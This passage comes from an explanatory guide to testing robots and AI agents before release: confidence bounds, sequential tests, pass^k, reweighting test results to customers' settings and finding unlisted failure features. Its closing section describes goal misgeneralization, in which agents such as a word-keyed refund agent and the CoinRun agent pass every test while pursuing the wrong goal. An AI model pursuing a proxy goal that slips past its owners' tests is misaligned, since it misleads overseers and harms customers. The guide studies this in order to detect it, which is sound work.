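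That claim covers only the average over these ten rooms. Even if the runs within each room are independent, the bound doesn't extend to rooms the firm never sampled. To make a claim about homes in general, the firm must use the ten room averages as its scores, so N = 10. The deduction then grows to 39 points and the guaranteed rate drops to 49%, and this still requires a random sample of homes. With the same 88% average from 100 randomly chosen homes, the firm could claim 76%.

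Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat less precise because it is so general. When each run either succeeds or fails, the Clopper–Pearson method can use the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of each possible number of failures. For 264 successes in 300 independent runs, it gives a lower bound of about 84% on the success rate. The zero-failure formula is a special case of this method.

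#### What a certificate covers

GS and colleagues use both methods in CORE-RL, which they designed for buyers who receive a controller from a vendor and cannot see inside it. They tested four controllers on each of three simulated tasks, running 10,000 episodes under each condition. An episode counted as a failure if the controller missed its goal or exceeded a safety limit. One controller for a simulated walking robot completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%, so a buyer who checked only task success would have accepted it.

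A controller passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. One that failed in 4.6% of episodes did not pass, because its upper bound was 5.1%. The overall confidence level was 90%. When GS and colleagues tested nine combinations of noise, they divided the permitted 10% error among the nine bounds, so that the chance that any bound was wrong stayed below 10%.

The resulting certificates apply only to the tested conditions. When a simulated robot had to reach a goal, the best controller passed the test, failing in 2.9% of episodes without added noise. It passed again when GS and colleagues added noise to its movements at 10% of their range, failing in 3.0%. But when they added noise to its sensor readings at only 5% of their range, it failed in 38.9%. A buyer could therefore rely on the certificate for a robot with imprecise motors, but not for one with imprecise sensors.

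Strictly, the guarantee covers only the tested noise levels, not even those between them, though a sudden jump in failures there may be unlikely. It also holds only in the simulator, and GS and colleagues say their method still needs a test in a real deployment. The firm's tests are limited in the same way, so neither the 81% nor the 49% covers a home with dim light, however many more runs the firm does in its ten well-lit rooms.

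The reward certificates give weak guarantees when the limits a and b are far apart. One controller earned an average reward of 26, but its guaranteed minimum was −274. The 300-point deduction corresponds to a permitted range of 20,000 points, which is too wide for even 10,000 episodes to produce a useful bound. An owner who wants a meaningful guarantee should choose a score with a narrow range, such as the share of the floor cleaned.

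### When may the owner stop early?

Test runs are slow, so owners like to watch the results arrive and stop once the answer looks clear. This is risky with an ordinary significance test. Suppose the firm compares a new version of its robot with the old one and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the two are equally good. The 5% is correct only if the firm fixes the number of runs in advance and tests for significance once. If it tests again after every batch and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises above 5%, because each test is another opportunity for one.

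*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equally good treatments when researchers repeat a test at the 5% significance level as results come in. The chance is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer a test called N-SCORE that allows a look after every trial. It keeps a running evidence score, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each version, the evaluator updates it:

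new X = old X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old versions, between 0 and 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, determines how much each result changes the evidence. N-SCORE adjusts ξ during the test, using only earlier trials. The evaluator declares the new version better as soon as X reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted error rate. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is 20.

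With a fixed weight of 0.5, a pair in which only the new version succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old version succeeds halves it. Pairs with equal results leave X unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 25.6, so the firm can stop. With one loss, the firm needs ten wins to stop.

The evaluator can check X at any time because X behaves like a gambler's money. If the new version is no better than the old one, the expected multiplier is at most 1, as in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. A gambler who starts such a game with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. The 5% limit therefore covers all the checks together. If X stays low, the firm can add trials or stop, but it can't conclude that the two versions are equal.

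The firm can use the same calculation to compare the robot with a fixed requirement instead of the old version. If it sets r₀ to 0.8 in every round and the robot's true average is 80% or lower, X has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

#### How many trials this saves

How many trials a sequential test saves depends on the size of the difference in success rates. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that wipes up spills. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug, and in 28% with a new towel and mug. Their sequential test, STEP, needed only 8 to 13 trials of each kind to detect the drop, although the researchers had run 50. When two models scored 68% and 76% at putting a carrot on a plate, 100 trials of each were not enough for STEP to distinguish them.

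The spill test also shows why the firm has to think about what it samples. The 50 trials with new objects all used the same new towel and mug, in ten starting arrangements repeated five times each. They are strong evidence about those two objects but weak evidence about how the robot copes with new objects in general.

N-SCORE can use partial credit as well as plain success. On five real-robot tasks, it needed about 45% fewer trials with partial credit than a fixed plan of 50 per version. In simulation, it needed about 70% fewer. In an apple-cutting task, it detected a difference after 29 trials per version with partial credit, while no method found one in 50 trials with plain success. But a version that earns more partial credit does not necessarily finish the task more often.

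Comparing many versions raises the risk of a false alarm, because ten versions form 45 pairs and each pair could produce one. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted error among the pairs and, once a pair is settled, passes its share to the others. This method needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than existing rigorous methods. It can also use simulated results to decide which pairs get larger shares, and its error guarantee holds even if the simulator is wrong.

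N-SCORE still relies on independent trials from the same mix of conditions. If the firm ran its first 30 trials in one room, X could exceed 20 because the new version suits that room. The firm should pick a new room at random for each pair of trials, or treat each room as one trial and score it by its average.

### Eight successes in a row

Customers use an agent repeatedly, and an average success rate doesn't show how often it will let them down over time. Testers of software agents use a measure written pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. For T tasks, where pₜ is the success rate on task t:

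pass^k = (1/T) × Σ pₜᵏ

Three refund agents can each succeed in 90% of runs but differ in pass^8, the chance of handling eight requests of the same type correctly. The first has a 90% chance on every type of request, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second always succeeds on half the types and has an 80% chance on the other half, so its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. The third always succeeds on nine types in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%.

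To estimate pass^k, the owner needs at least k runs of each task. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high a figure on average. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs and k is 8, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and 9 of those leave out the failed run, so the estimate for that task is 9/45, or 20%. An estimate from one task is very rough, but the errors tend to cancel out over many tasks.

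The measure depends directly on ρ. For two attempts, pass^2 equals μ² + ρμ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two agents with 73% accuracy, one with ρ = 0.66 and the other with ρ = 0.30. The first would succeed twice in a row on 66% of tasks and the second on 59%. A high ρ makes repeated tests less informative about the average but makes the agent more predictable.

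### Which variety is worth adding?

Testing in more rooms improves the firm's evidence more than extra runs in the same rooms do. Owners of software agents face a harder choice, because they can vary the tasks, the kind of benchmark, or the scaffold, which is the software that supplies a model's tools and memory. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice with results from 22 agent benchmarks. It uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources.

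The method starts from the claim that the tester wants to make. Differences that support the claim are signal, and differences that could change the result for unrelated reasons are noise. Reliability is the signal's share of the total, from 0 to 1. If the claim is that one model is better than another whatever the scaffold, the reliability of the ranking on one benchmark is:

R = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(ts))

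M is the variance between models. MT measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, MS measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t but doesn't change MS/s. If M and MS are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, R cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks the test includes. With eight scaffolds, the limit would be 0.89.

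Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the nine benchmarks they analysed individually. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On a web-browsing benchmark that already had 300 tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks helped far more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

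An owner usually releases one model in one scaffold, and the results for that case are more encouraging. When Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems instead of models, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what the test is meant to measure. The airline therefore doesn't need to try its model in eight scaffolds it will never use, but it must test the exact system it will release, since another scaffold can change which tasks the model solves.

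A reliable ranking is not enough for a release decision, because the airline needs to know whether its agent fails too often, not only whether it fails less often than a rival. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar gap when predicting agents' full scores from a subset of tasks. When the agents' scaffold was new to the prediction method, the best method ranked 90% of pairs of agents correctly but explained only 65% of the variation in scores. It explained 90% of the variation when it could also learn from other agents with the same scaffold.

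Ndzomga suggests saving money by testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because those tasks best separate good agents from bad ones. This works for ranking agents on a leaderboard, but not for deciding whether to release one. The airline would skip the easy requests that make up most of its traffic, so it would miss a rare but costly mistake on a routine refund.

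Tests are most useful to an owner when they vary whatever will differ between customers. For the cleaning robot, that means homes. For the refund agent, whose model and scaffold will stay the same, it means types of request, phrasings and states of the booking system. Hardy and colleagues caution that even a result that holds across many benchmark-like tasks does not show that the benchmark represents real use. If all the airline's test requests come from the same three members of staff, a thousand more from them will mostly test how the agent handles those three people's writing.

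## How can test-room data show which features of customers' settings will defeat the design?

In 300 test runs, the cleaning robot succeeded 95% of the time on hard floors but only 60% of the time on thick rugs, which suggests that thick rugs could defeat the design in customers' settings. A maker can look for such features methodically by listing those that could matter, recording them for every run, working out how success depends on them, and finding out how common each one is among customers. It can then rank the features by the harm they will probably do and see which ones its tests never included.

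### Listing the features

For a home robot, research on people's homes provides a first list of features. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) mentions uneven floors, steps, narrow corridors, clutter, pets, visitors, noise, and light that changes through the day. Its comparison of private homes with care homes adds whether anyone is there to help, which a photograph would not show. Care-home staff can learn to reset a stuck robot, but a private household may have nobody who knows how. Care-home corridors also contain walkers, wheelchairs and hoists, so a firm that sells to both markets has to count features separately for each.

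Agia adds features that affect a robot's control model more than they affect its wheels, such as the shape and position of an object, the phrasing of an instruction, and irrelevant things in the background.

The car industry often organises such lists with the classification tree method. The tester splits each aspect of the setting into mutually exclusive values, such as hard floor, short carpet and thick rug, and builds a scenario by taking one value from each branch. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* cites the method as an example from conventional testing, but argues that a complex domain needs more general concepts than trees. Ten features with four values each have too many combinations for an owner to test, but only 720 pairs of values. Pairs are a sensible first target because, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports, most failures in ordinary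 software come from interactions between only a few parameters. Each run covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 720.

For software agents, the features mostly describe the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales for what a task demands of a language model. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, including quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information, and has a language model rate each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. In tests with 15 models and 63 tasks, such ratings predicted success on individual new tasks better than methods that learn directly from the task's text. The airline would still have to add features specific to its business, such as the form of payment or the number of airlines on a booking.

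### Recording more than pass or fail

For every run, the firm should log the features of the room, the result, any near miss and any human intervention. If an engineer lifts the robot off the fringe of a rug and it then finishes the floor, a log that records only "success" is misleading, because no engineer will be there to free the robot in a customer's home.

A plain score can also hide the reason for a failure. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a robot model that had to stack three bowls in 25 different layouts. It failed six times, and the benchmark scored each failure 15 out of 100. SPECOLA measures each requirement separately, such as how far each bowl tilts and whether the arms return to their starting positions. These measurements showed that two of the six runs had failed in opposite ways and the other four had both faults. Engineers would need different repairs for the two faults, but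 the benchmark's score did not distinguish between them.

Such measurements also make successful runs more useful, because they show near misses. If the tilt limit is 45 degrees, a bowl tilted 44 degrees passes, but only just. When failures are rare, near misses may be the only sign that a feature is bringing the robot close to its limit.

The firm should log numbers rather than categories where it can, because a small change can have a large effect. In one simulated task in *WorldFailBench* (2026), a robot succeeded every time when a cup was 20 cm from its usual place and never when it was 24 cm away. An engineer who had logged both positions as "cup moved" would have seen a 50% success rate with no explanation. Similarly, the height of a rug's pile in millimetres is more informative than the word "thick".

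### Relating features to success

With two types of floor, the firm can simply compare success rates. With more features it needs a statistical model, and logistic regression is the usual first choice. For two features x₁ and x₂, it estimates the chance of success p from:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how much each feature matters alone, and b₁₂ measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a rug might be harmless in an empty room but stop the robot in a cluttered one.

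Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, fitted a model of this kind to simulated runs of a robot arm that picks up objects and places them. Kim, who works for a company that develops such tests, found that the weight of the object and the friction of its surface interact. Success and failure are equally likely when the friction coefficient μ has this value for an object of m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

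A 0.5 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56 for the arm to have an even chance of succeeding, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. Above roughly 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value tested, so the model predicts that the arm will usually fail whatever the surface. An engineer can state this as a weight limit in the product's manual.

The model is far from perfect. Given one random success and one random failure, it assigns the success the better chance 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure, the AUC, can also be high for a model that has no information about the features. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, gave every task the same difficulty and still obtained an AUC of 0.715, because the calculation also used the agents' abilities, and better agents succeed more often. An owner who pools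 results from several versions of its agent could get a misleadingly high AUC for the same reason.

Logistic regression also assumes that the chance of success changes gradually, so it would blur a sudden drop like the one with the cup. The number of rooms limits how many features it can handle. With ten rooms, it can estimate the effects of at most nine features that stay the same within a room, and in practice far fewer.

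#### Predicting which software tasks will fail

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied the idea to agents that write computer code. Their formula for the chance of success has the same shape:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

They estimated the difficulty of untried tasks from the problem statement, the state of the existing code, the tests that the solution must pass, and a reference solution. On all four benchmarks they examined, these estimates predicted success better than the agent's average success rate did. An airline could not use a reference solution for a live request, because nobody has written one yet, but it could use the state of the booking and the rules that the refund must satisfy.

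The predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Krsteski and Meyer examined 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty ranks was 0.40 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it did not. The airline can use such a model to decide which requests to test first, but it shouldn't skip a test because the model predicts success.

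### From the test rooms to the customers' homes

The firm's 300 runs give 88% because 80% of them were on hard floors. Among its customers, only 40% of homes have hard floors and 60% have thick rugs. With the same success rate on each type of floor, the forecast is:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

The robot would therefore fail in 26% of runs instead of 12%. If each of the 5,000 homes ran it once a day, about 1,300 runs a day would fail, 1,200 of them on rugs.

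The firm can also obtain the forecast by giving each run a weight, which is the feature's share among customers divided by its share in the tests:

w(x) = P(x among customers) / P(x in tests)

A run on a hard floor has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a run on a rug has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average of the 300 results is again 74%.

This requires a description of customers' homes, but no test runs in them. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) explains the method for medicine. Before regulators approve a drug, only a small number of trial participants have taken it, but hospital records describe many other patients who might. The robot firm could ask people who have ordered the robot for photographs of their floors, or survey a random sample of households. The airline has an easier job, because its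 logs already contain the requests that human clerks handled last year.

Dahabreh and colleagues also describe an alternative to weighting. The owner fits a model that predicts success from a setting's features, then averages its predictions over the customers' features. The two methods give the same answer when floor type is the only feature, but they can differ when there are many. A third method combines them, and its estimate is still sound if either the model of success or the model used for the weights is wrong, but not both.

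#### The price of reweighting

Unequal weights make the forecast less precise, because a few runs then determine most of the answer. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights of the 240 runs on hard floors and the 60 on rugs add up to 300, and the squares of the weights add up to 600, so the effective sample size is 300²/600 = 150 runs. The firm lost half its evidence by testing in the wrong mix of rooms. Applying the same formula to rooms instead of runs gives an effective sample size of 5 rooms out of 10.

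If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on the forecast is about 7.5 percentage points either way. Almost all of it comes from the 60 runs on rugs. With the same 300 runs, the firm could have reduced the margin to about 4.3 points by doing 69 on hard floors and 231 on rugs. This split gives a floor type more runs the more common it is among customers and the more its results vary. The extra rug runs should be in new rooms, not the same two rooms.

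#### Which feature should the engineers fix first?

The firm can estimate the harm a feature does by multiplying the share of customers who have it by the number of extra failures it causes and by the cost of each failure. The feature with the most failures may not do the most harm. Suppose the firm has also logged loose cables and pet bowls, and has estimated the costs below.

| Feature | Customers with it | Extra failures per 100 runs | Cost per failure | Average cost per 100 runs |
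|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick rug | 60% | 35 | $2 | $42 |
| Loose cables | 30% | 4 | $40 | $48 |
| Pet bowls | 25% | 10 | $5 | $12.50 |
| Dim light | 35% | Unknown, at most 74 | $2 | Unknown, at most $52 |

Cables rarely stop the robot, but they rank first among the measured features because each tangled brush needs a repair visit. Dim light could cause greater losses than any of them, so a test in the dark should rank high on the list even though nobody has seen the robot fail there. An owner should set a separate pass-or-fail limit for severe harm, such as an injury, rather than include it in this calculation.

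### What reweighting cannot repair

#### Rugs, or something else in the same two rooms?

The firm has tested rugs in only two rooms, and those rooms may have other things in common. If both contain a low sofa that traps the robot, and none of the other eight rooms does, then rugs and sofas appear in exactly the same runs. Statisticians call such features confounded, and no statistical model can separate their effects.

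If the sofas are to blame and only one customer in ten has one, the robot will succeed in about 91.5% of runs (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%), not 74%, and the engineers would waste months on better wheels. The firm can easily check by laying rugs in a few of the hard-floored rooms and taking up the rugs in the other two. If the robot then fails in the rooms that gained rugs and succeeds in the rooms that lost them, the rugs are causing the failures.

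Published comparisons can have the same flaw. In Kim's simulations, an arm with a suction gripper succeeded in 74.3% of runs, compared with 33.3% for an arm with a two-fingered gripper. But the tests of the suction gripper did not vary friction, object size or shape, which were among the strongest predictors of failure for the two-fingered arm. A buyer can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the gripper and how much from an easier test.

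#### No weight for a dark room

Every test room was well lit. If 35% of customers run the robot in dim light, the weight for dim light is 0.35 divided by 0, which has no value. For reweighting to work, the tests must satisfy an overlap condition:

for every x with P(x among customers) > 0, P(x in tests) > 0

Here, x is a full combination of the features that affect success. Dahabreh and colleagues call the condition "positivity of trial participation". In their version, every type of patient in the target population must have some chance of being in the trial.

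Without overlap, the firm can only calculate limits on the overall success rate. Assuming the 74% success rate holds in the 65% of homes that are well lit, the overall rate is between 48%, if the robot always fails in dim light, and 83%, if it always succeeds there.

*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a gap in test data. A firm that picks its test homes at random may happen to draw none with dim light, but more homes from the same source would eventually include some. If the firm tests only in its own brightly lit building, the gap is structural, and more of the same tests would never fill it. The firm then has to add an assumption or narrow the group of customers its claim covers. For the robot, it might assume that a laser scanner works equally well in the dark, or it might claim that the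 robot is for lit rooms only. The firm could also switch off the lamps and test, or try simulated or altered scenes first.

*Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) points out that overlap between the tests and customers' settings gets harder to check as the list of features grows. A practical compromise is to count the pairs of feature values that never occur together in the tests. The owner should compare its tests with customers' actual settings, not just with its own stated domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) makes this point for driverless cars, which have to deal safely with the conditions they meet, including those they weren't designed for.

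### Choosing the next test

An owner that knows where it has little evidence still has to decide which tests to run first. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model to choose the next test after each trial. They tested a real robot arm on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's position, and scored each attempt by how far the robot got through the task.

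Their method needs a surrogate model, which predicts the robot's score in untested conditions from its scores in tested ones. One of the surrogates they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar scores. It measures the similarity of two conditions x and x′ as:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

The constant σ² sets how widely scores vary overall. Each feature i has its own length scale ℓᵢ, estimated from the results. A short length scale means that the score changes quickly with that feature, so the feature matters a great deal. The Gaussian process also gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the tested conditions.

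The combination that worked best was a different surrogate, a set of four small neural networks trained on the same results from different random starting points, with a rule that picks the condition about which they disagree most. For a pass-or-fail result, the rule gives each condition this score:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a 50% chance and 0 for a certainty. Suppose two networks predict a 95% chance of success in dim light and the other two predict 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29, so the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. A test would show which predictions are right. If all four networks predict 50%, the score is 0 because their predictions are the same, and one more trial would add little information.

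To measure how many trials the adaptive methods save, Liao and colleagues first ran the robot once in each of the 2,331 feasible combinations of task and conditions, at about a minute per run. They then used the recorded results to simulate an evaluator who was limited to 100 trials and chose them one at a time, the first 30 at random. The adaptive methods typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy of random testing, and 50 to 65 fewer to match it on a measure that also rewards accurate estimates of uncertainty.

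These savings are useful but modest, and random testing also did well. The replay assumed that the robot behaves the same way in the same conditions. Liao and colleagues had observed this in their robot, but it would not hold for every agent. There were only three features, and lighting was constant. The researchers expect larger savings with more features but haven't yet shown this.

In the same trials, the robot's score depended most on the object's position, a little less on the camera and least on the table's height. This ranking partly reflects the size of the changes, because the researchers moved the camera by about 75 cm and the table by only 2.5 cm. An owner should compare features over the range they will have in customers' settings, because a feature can look harmless if the tests barely change it.

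An adaptive method concentrates on conditions where success is uncertain, so its average result doesn't predict how often the design will succeed for customers. In Kim's simulations, the same controller for a two-fingered arm succeeded in 33.3% of runs when he spread the conditions evenly and in 63.9% when he concentrated them where success was in doubt. To make a forecast, the firm should have the surrogate predict success in each condition and weight the predictions by how common the conditions are among customers. It can use the same weights to choose its tests. One of the rules that Liao and colleagues tried picks the test that most reduces the total uncertainty over all conditions. They counted every condition equally, but common ones could count more.

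### When a pilot does worse than the forecast

The 74% also depends on the assumption that a given type of floor produces the same success rate in customers' homes as in the test rooms. This assumption fails if customers' rugs have fringes and the firm's rugs do not. Dahabreh and colleagues call the equivalent assumption in medicine strong and say it cannot be tested with the trial data.

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested how well results at one site predict those at another after adjusting for age, education, political views and other recorded characteristics. It used 680 studies from 65 sites, in which laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments on different people. The adjustment did not reliably bring the predictions closer to the actual results, and the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time.

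More encouragingly, they also found that the unrecorded difference between two sites was usually no larger than the recorded one, measured in standard deviations. The firm can use this as a rough guide. Rugs are in 60% of homes and 20% of tests, a difference of one standard deviation (0.4/√(0.2 × 0.8) = 1). The variation in results that floor type does not explain has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so an unrecorded difference also of one standard deviation could put the true success rate anywhere between 45% and 100%.

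The rule may not transfer to robots, and an owner could exploit it. The recorded difference is an average over features, so an owner could shrink the margin from 29 points to 9 by logging nine more features that match perfectly, without running any new tests. Jin and colleagues also limit their finding to sites that tried to do the same thing and differed by accident, which doesn't describe a firm that picked its test rooms for convenience.

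Only results from customers' settings can answer the question. Suppose the firm runs a pilot in customers' well-lit homes with the expected mix of floors. The robot succeeds in 94% of runs on hard floors and 50% on rugs, or 67.6% overall. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for splitting the drop from 88% to 67.6% into the part due to the changed mix of settings and the part due to a changed relation between features and success.

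The method compares the two sets of results on a shared mix, which gives most weight to features that are common both in the tests and among customers. If a feature's share is p in the tests and q among customers, its share in the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q). For the robot, the shared mix is 64% hard floors and 36% rugs.

| Mix of floors | Success rates from | Overall success | Drop from the row above |
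|---|---|---|---|
| Test rooms | Test rooms | 88.0% | |
| Shared | Test rooms | 82.4% | 5.6 points |
| Shared | Pilot | 78.2% | 4.2 points |
| Customers | Pilot | 67.6% | 10.6 points |

The second and fourth rows, where only the mix changes, account for about 16 points, and the third row, where only the success rates for each floor change, accounts for about 4. The split depends on which shared mix is used. Using the customers' own mix instead would make the parts 14 and 6.4 points. Cai and colleagues report that reasonable choices usually lead to the same conclusions.

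Each part of a drop in accuracy calls for a different response. Researchers showed this with models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. These models only make predictions, but the same reasoning applies to an agent. One model had learned from data with too many people aged 25 or under. The researchers gave the older people in the data more weight in training, and accuracy in the general population rose from 69% to 80%. A second model had learned only from people aged 25 or under. Its data had no older people to reweight, so the researchers needed new data, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

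A third model, trained on data from West Virginia, was right about only 61% of people in Maryland. Here the relation had changed, because people in Maryland tend to be better educated and the researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. When they added education to the West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any new training data from Maryland.

The firm already knew that rugs were hard for the cleaning robot, so it needs a design that copes better with them to address the 16 points. To address the other 4, it needs to look more closely at the customers' rugs. Success on hard floors hardly changed, so the missing feature probably has to do with the rugs, such as their fringes or whether they slide.

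### Features that nobody listed

The forecast depends on the list of features, which contains only what its author thought of. Nobody testing a litter robot on a synthetic lawn would have written down that bottle caps can sink into real grass. No weight can correct the forecast for an unrecorded feature, but such a feature can still leave traces in the data, and an owner can look for them.

#### Failures that the model does not explain

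The robot failed 12 times in 240 runs on hard floors, or about 1.5 times per room. Suppose eight of the 12 failures occurred in the same room. If the hard-floored rooms were all alike, the chance of any room having that many failures would be below 1 in 1,000. Something about that room that isn't on the list therefore matters. An engineer who inspects the room might find a mirrored wardrobe that the robot mistakes for open floor.

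Krsteski and Meyer recommend the same check for software agents. A task that turns out much harder than its features predict may be impossible, or its scoring may be faulty. A task that turns out much easier may have been in the model's training data. The airline should therefore have someone read the surprising successes as well as the surprising failures. The check misses an agent that pursues the wrong goal but happens to succeed in every test room, because there are no failures to explain.

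#### Failures that resemble one another

Nobody can inspect thousands of failures one by one. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used one AI model to suggest a cause for each failure from the images recorded around it, and another to sort the suggestions into groups. They gave the models no list of causes. For a robot that bumped into things while driving around a simulated office, the groups included thin protruding objects, blank walls and gaps that were too narrow. Several causes, such as glass doors, matched ones researchers had earlier found by hand.

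The groups were useful for repairs. The researchers collected 40,000 new training samples in the kinds of places the groups described, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%.

The suggested causes are not always right. They matched the experts' explanations for 76% of a set of simulated kitchen failures and 57% of failures in real robot videos. The method also uses only failures, so a feature present in every room would appear in every group. The firm should therefore also check how often a suspected feature occurs in successful runs. Rugs were present in 24 of the 36 failures (67%) but only 36 of the 264 successes (14%), so they remain a plausible cause.

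#### Settings that look unlike the test rooms

If the firm has photographs of customers' homes, it can search for unlisted features before any failure occurs. It can train a classifier to tell these photographs from pictures of its test rooms, and then check which features the classifier relies on. Cai and colleagues used such a classifier to find the shared mix in their census example, and it relied most on age, which was the feature that differed. For the robot, the classifier might rely on dark windows or toys on the floor. Some differences, such as wall colour, will be irrelevant, so an engineer has to decide which ones to test.

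An agent can also fail on an image that looks familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the parts of a domain that a model doesn't adequately cover from errors within the part it does cover, such as errors on a traffic sign that it failed to learn in training. A search for unusual images would find the gaps in coverage but probably not the errors within the covered part, which only a test can expose.

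All these searches work only on features that occur somewhere in the owner's data, so the best protection against an incomplete list is to test in randomly chosen homes, which can have features nobody listed. Even 59 random homes would probably miss a feature found in only one home in 1,000, though about five of the firm's 5,000 customers would have it.

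## Can an agent pass every test and still pursue the wrong goal?

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can pass every test, leaving its owner no failures to examine. Suppose the airline's policy is to refund passengers whose flights it cancelled, and the airline has written 200 test requests for its refund agent. In 100 of them, the airline cancelled the flight and the passenger's message contains the word "cancelled". In the other 100, neither is true.

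| Did the airline cancel? | Is "cancelled" in the message? | Test requests | Agent that follows the booking record | Agent that follows the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | Refunds | Refunds |
| No | No | 100 | Refuses | Refuses |
| No | Yes | 0 | Refuses | Refunds |
| Yes | No | 0 | Refunds | Refuses |

Both agents score 100%, and they would still score the same on a thousand more requests of the first two kinds. Customers will also send the other two kinds, such as "I cancelled my holiday because I was ill" and "my plane never left".

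The rugs and sofas in the cleaning robot's test rooms were confounded in the same way, but in that case the robot's failures alerted the firm. An agent's "goal" here means the outcome its behaviour steers towards, and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

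Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A robot that gets stuck on a rug has a capability failure instead. The researchers consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

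To interpret a success score, an owner has to know how often an agent with the wrong goal would succeed by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so the 59% is weak evidence that the first agent usually looked for the coin.

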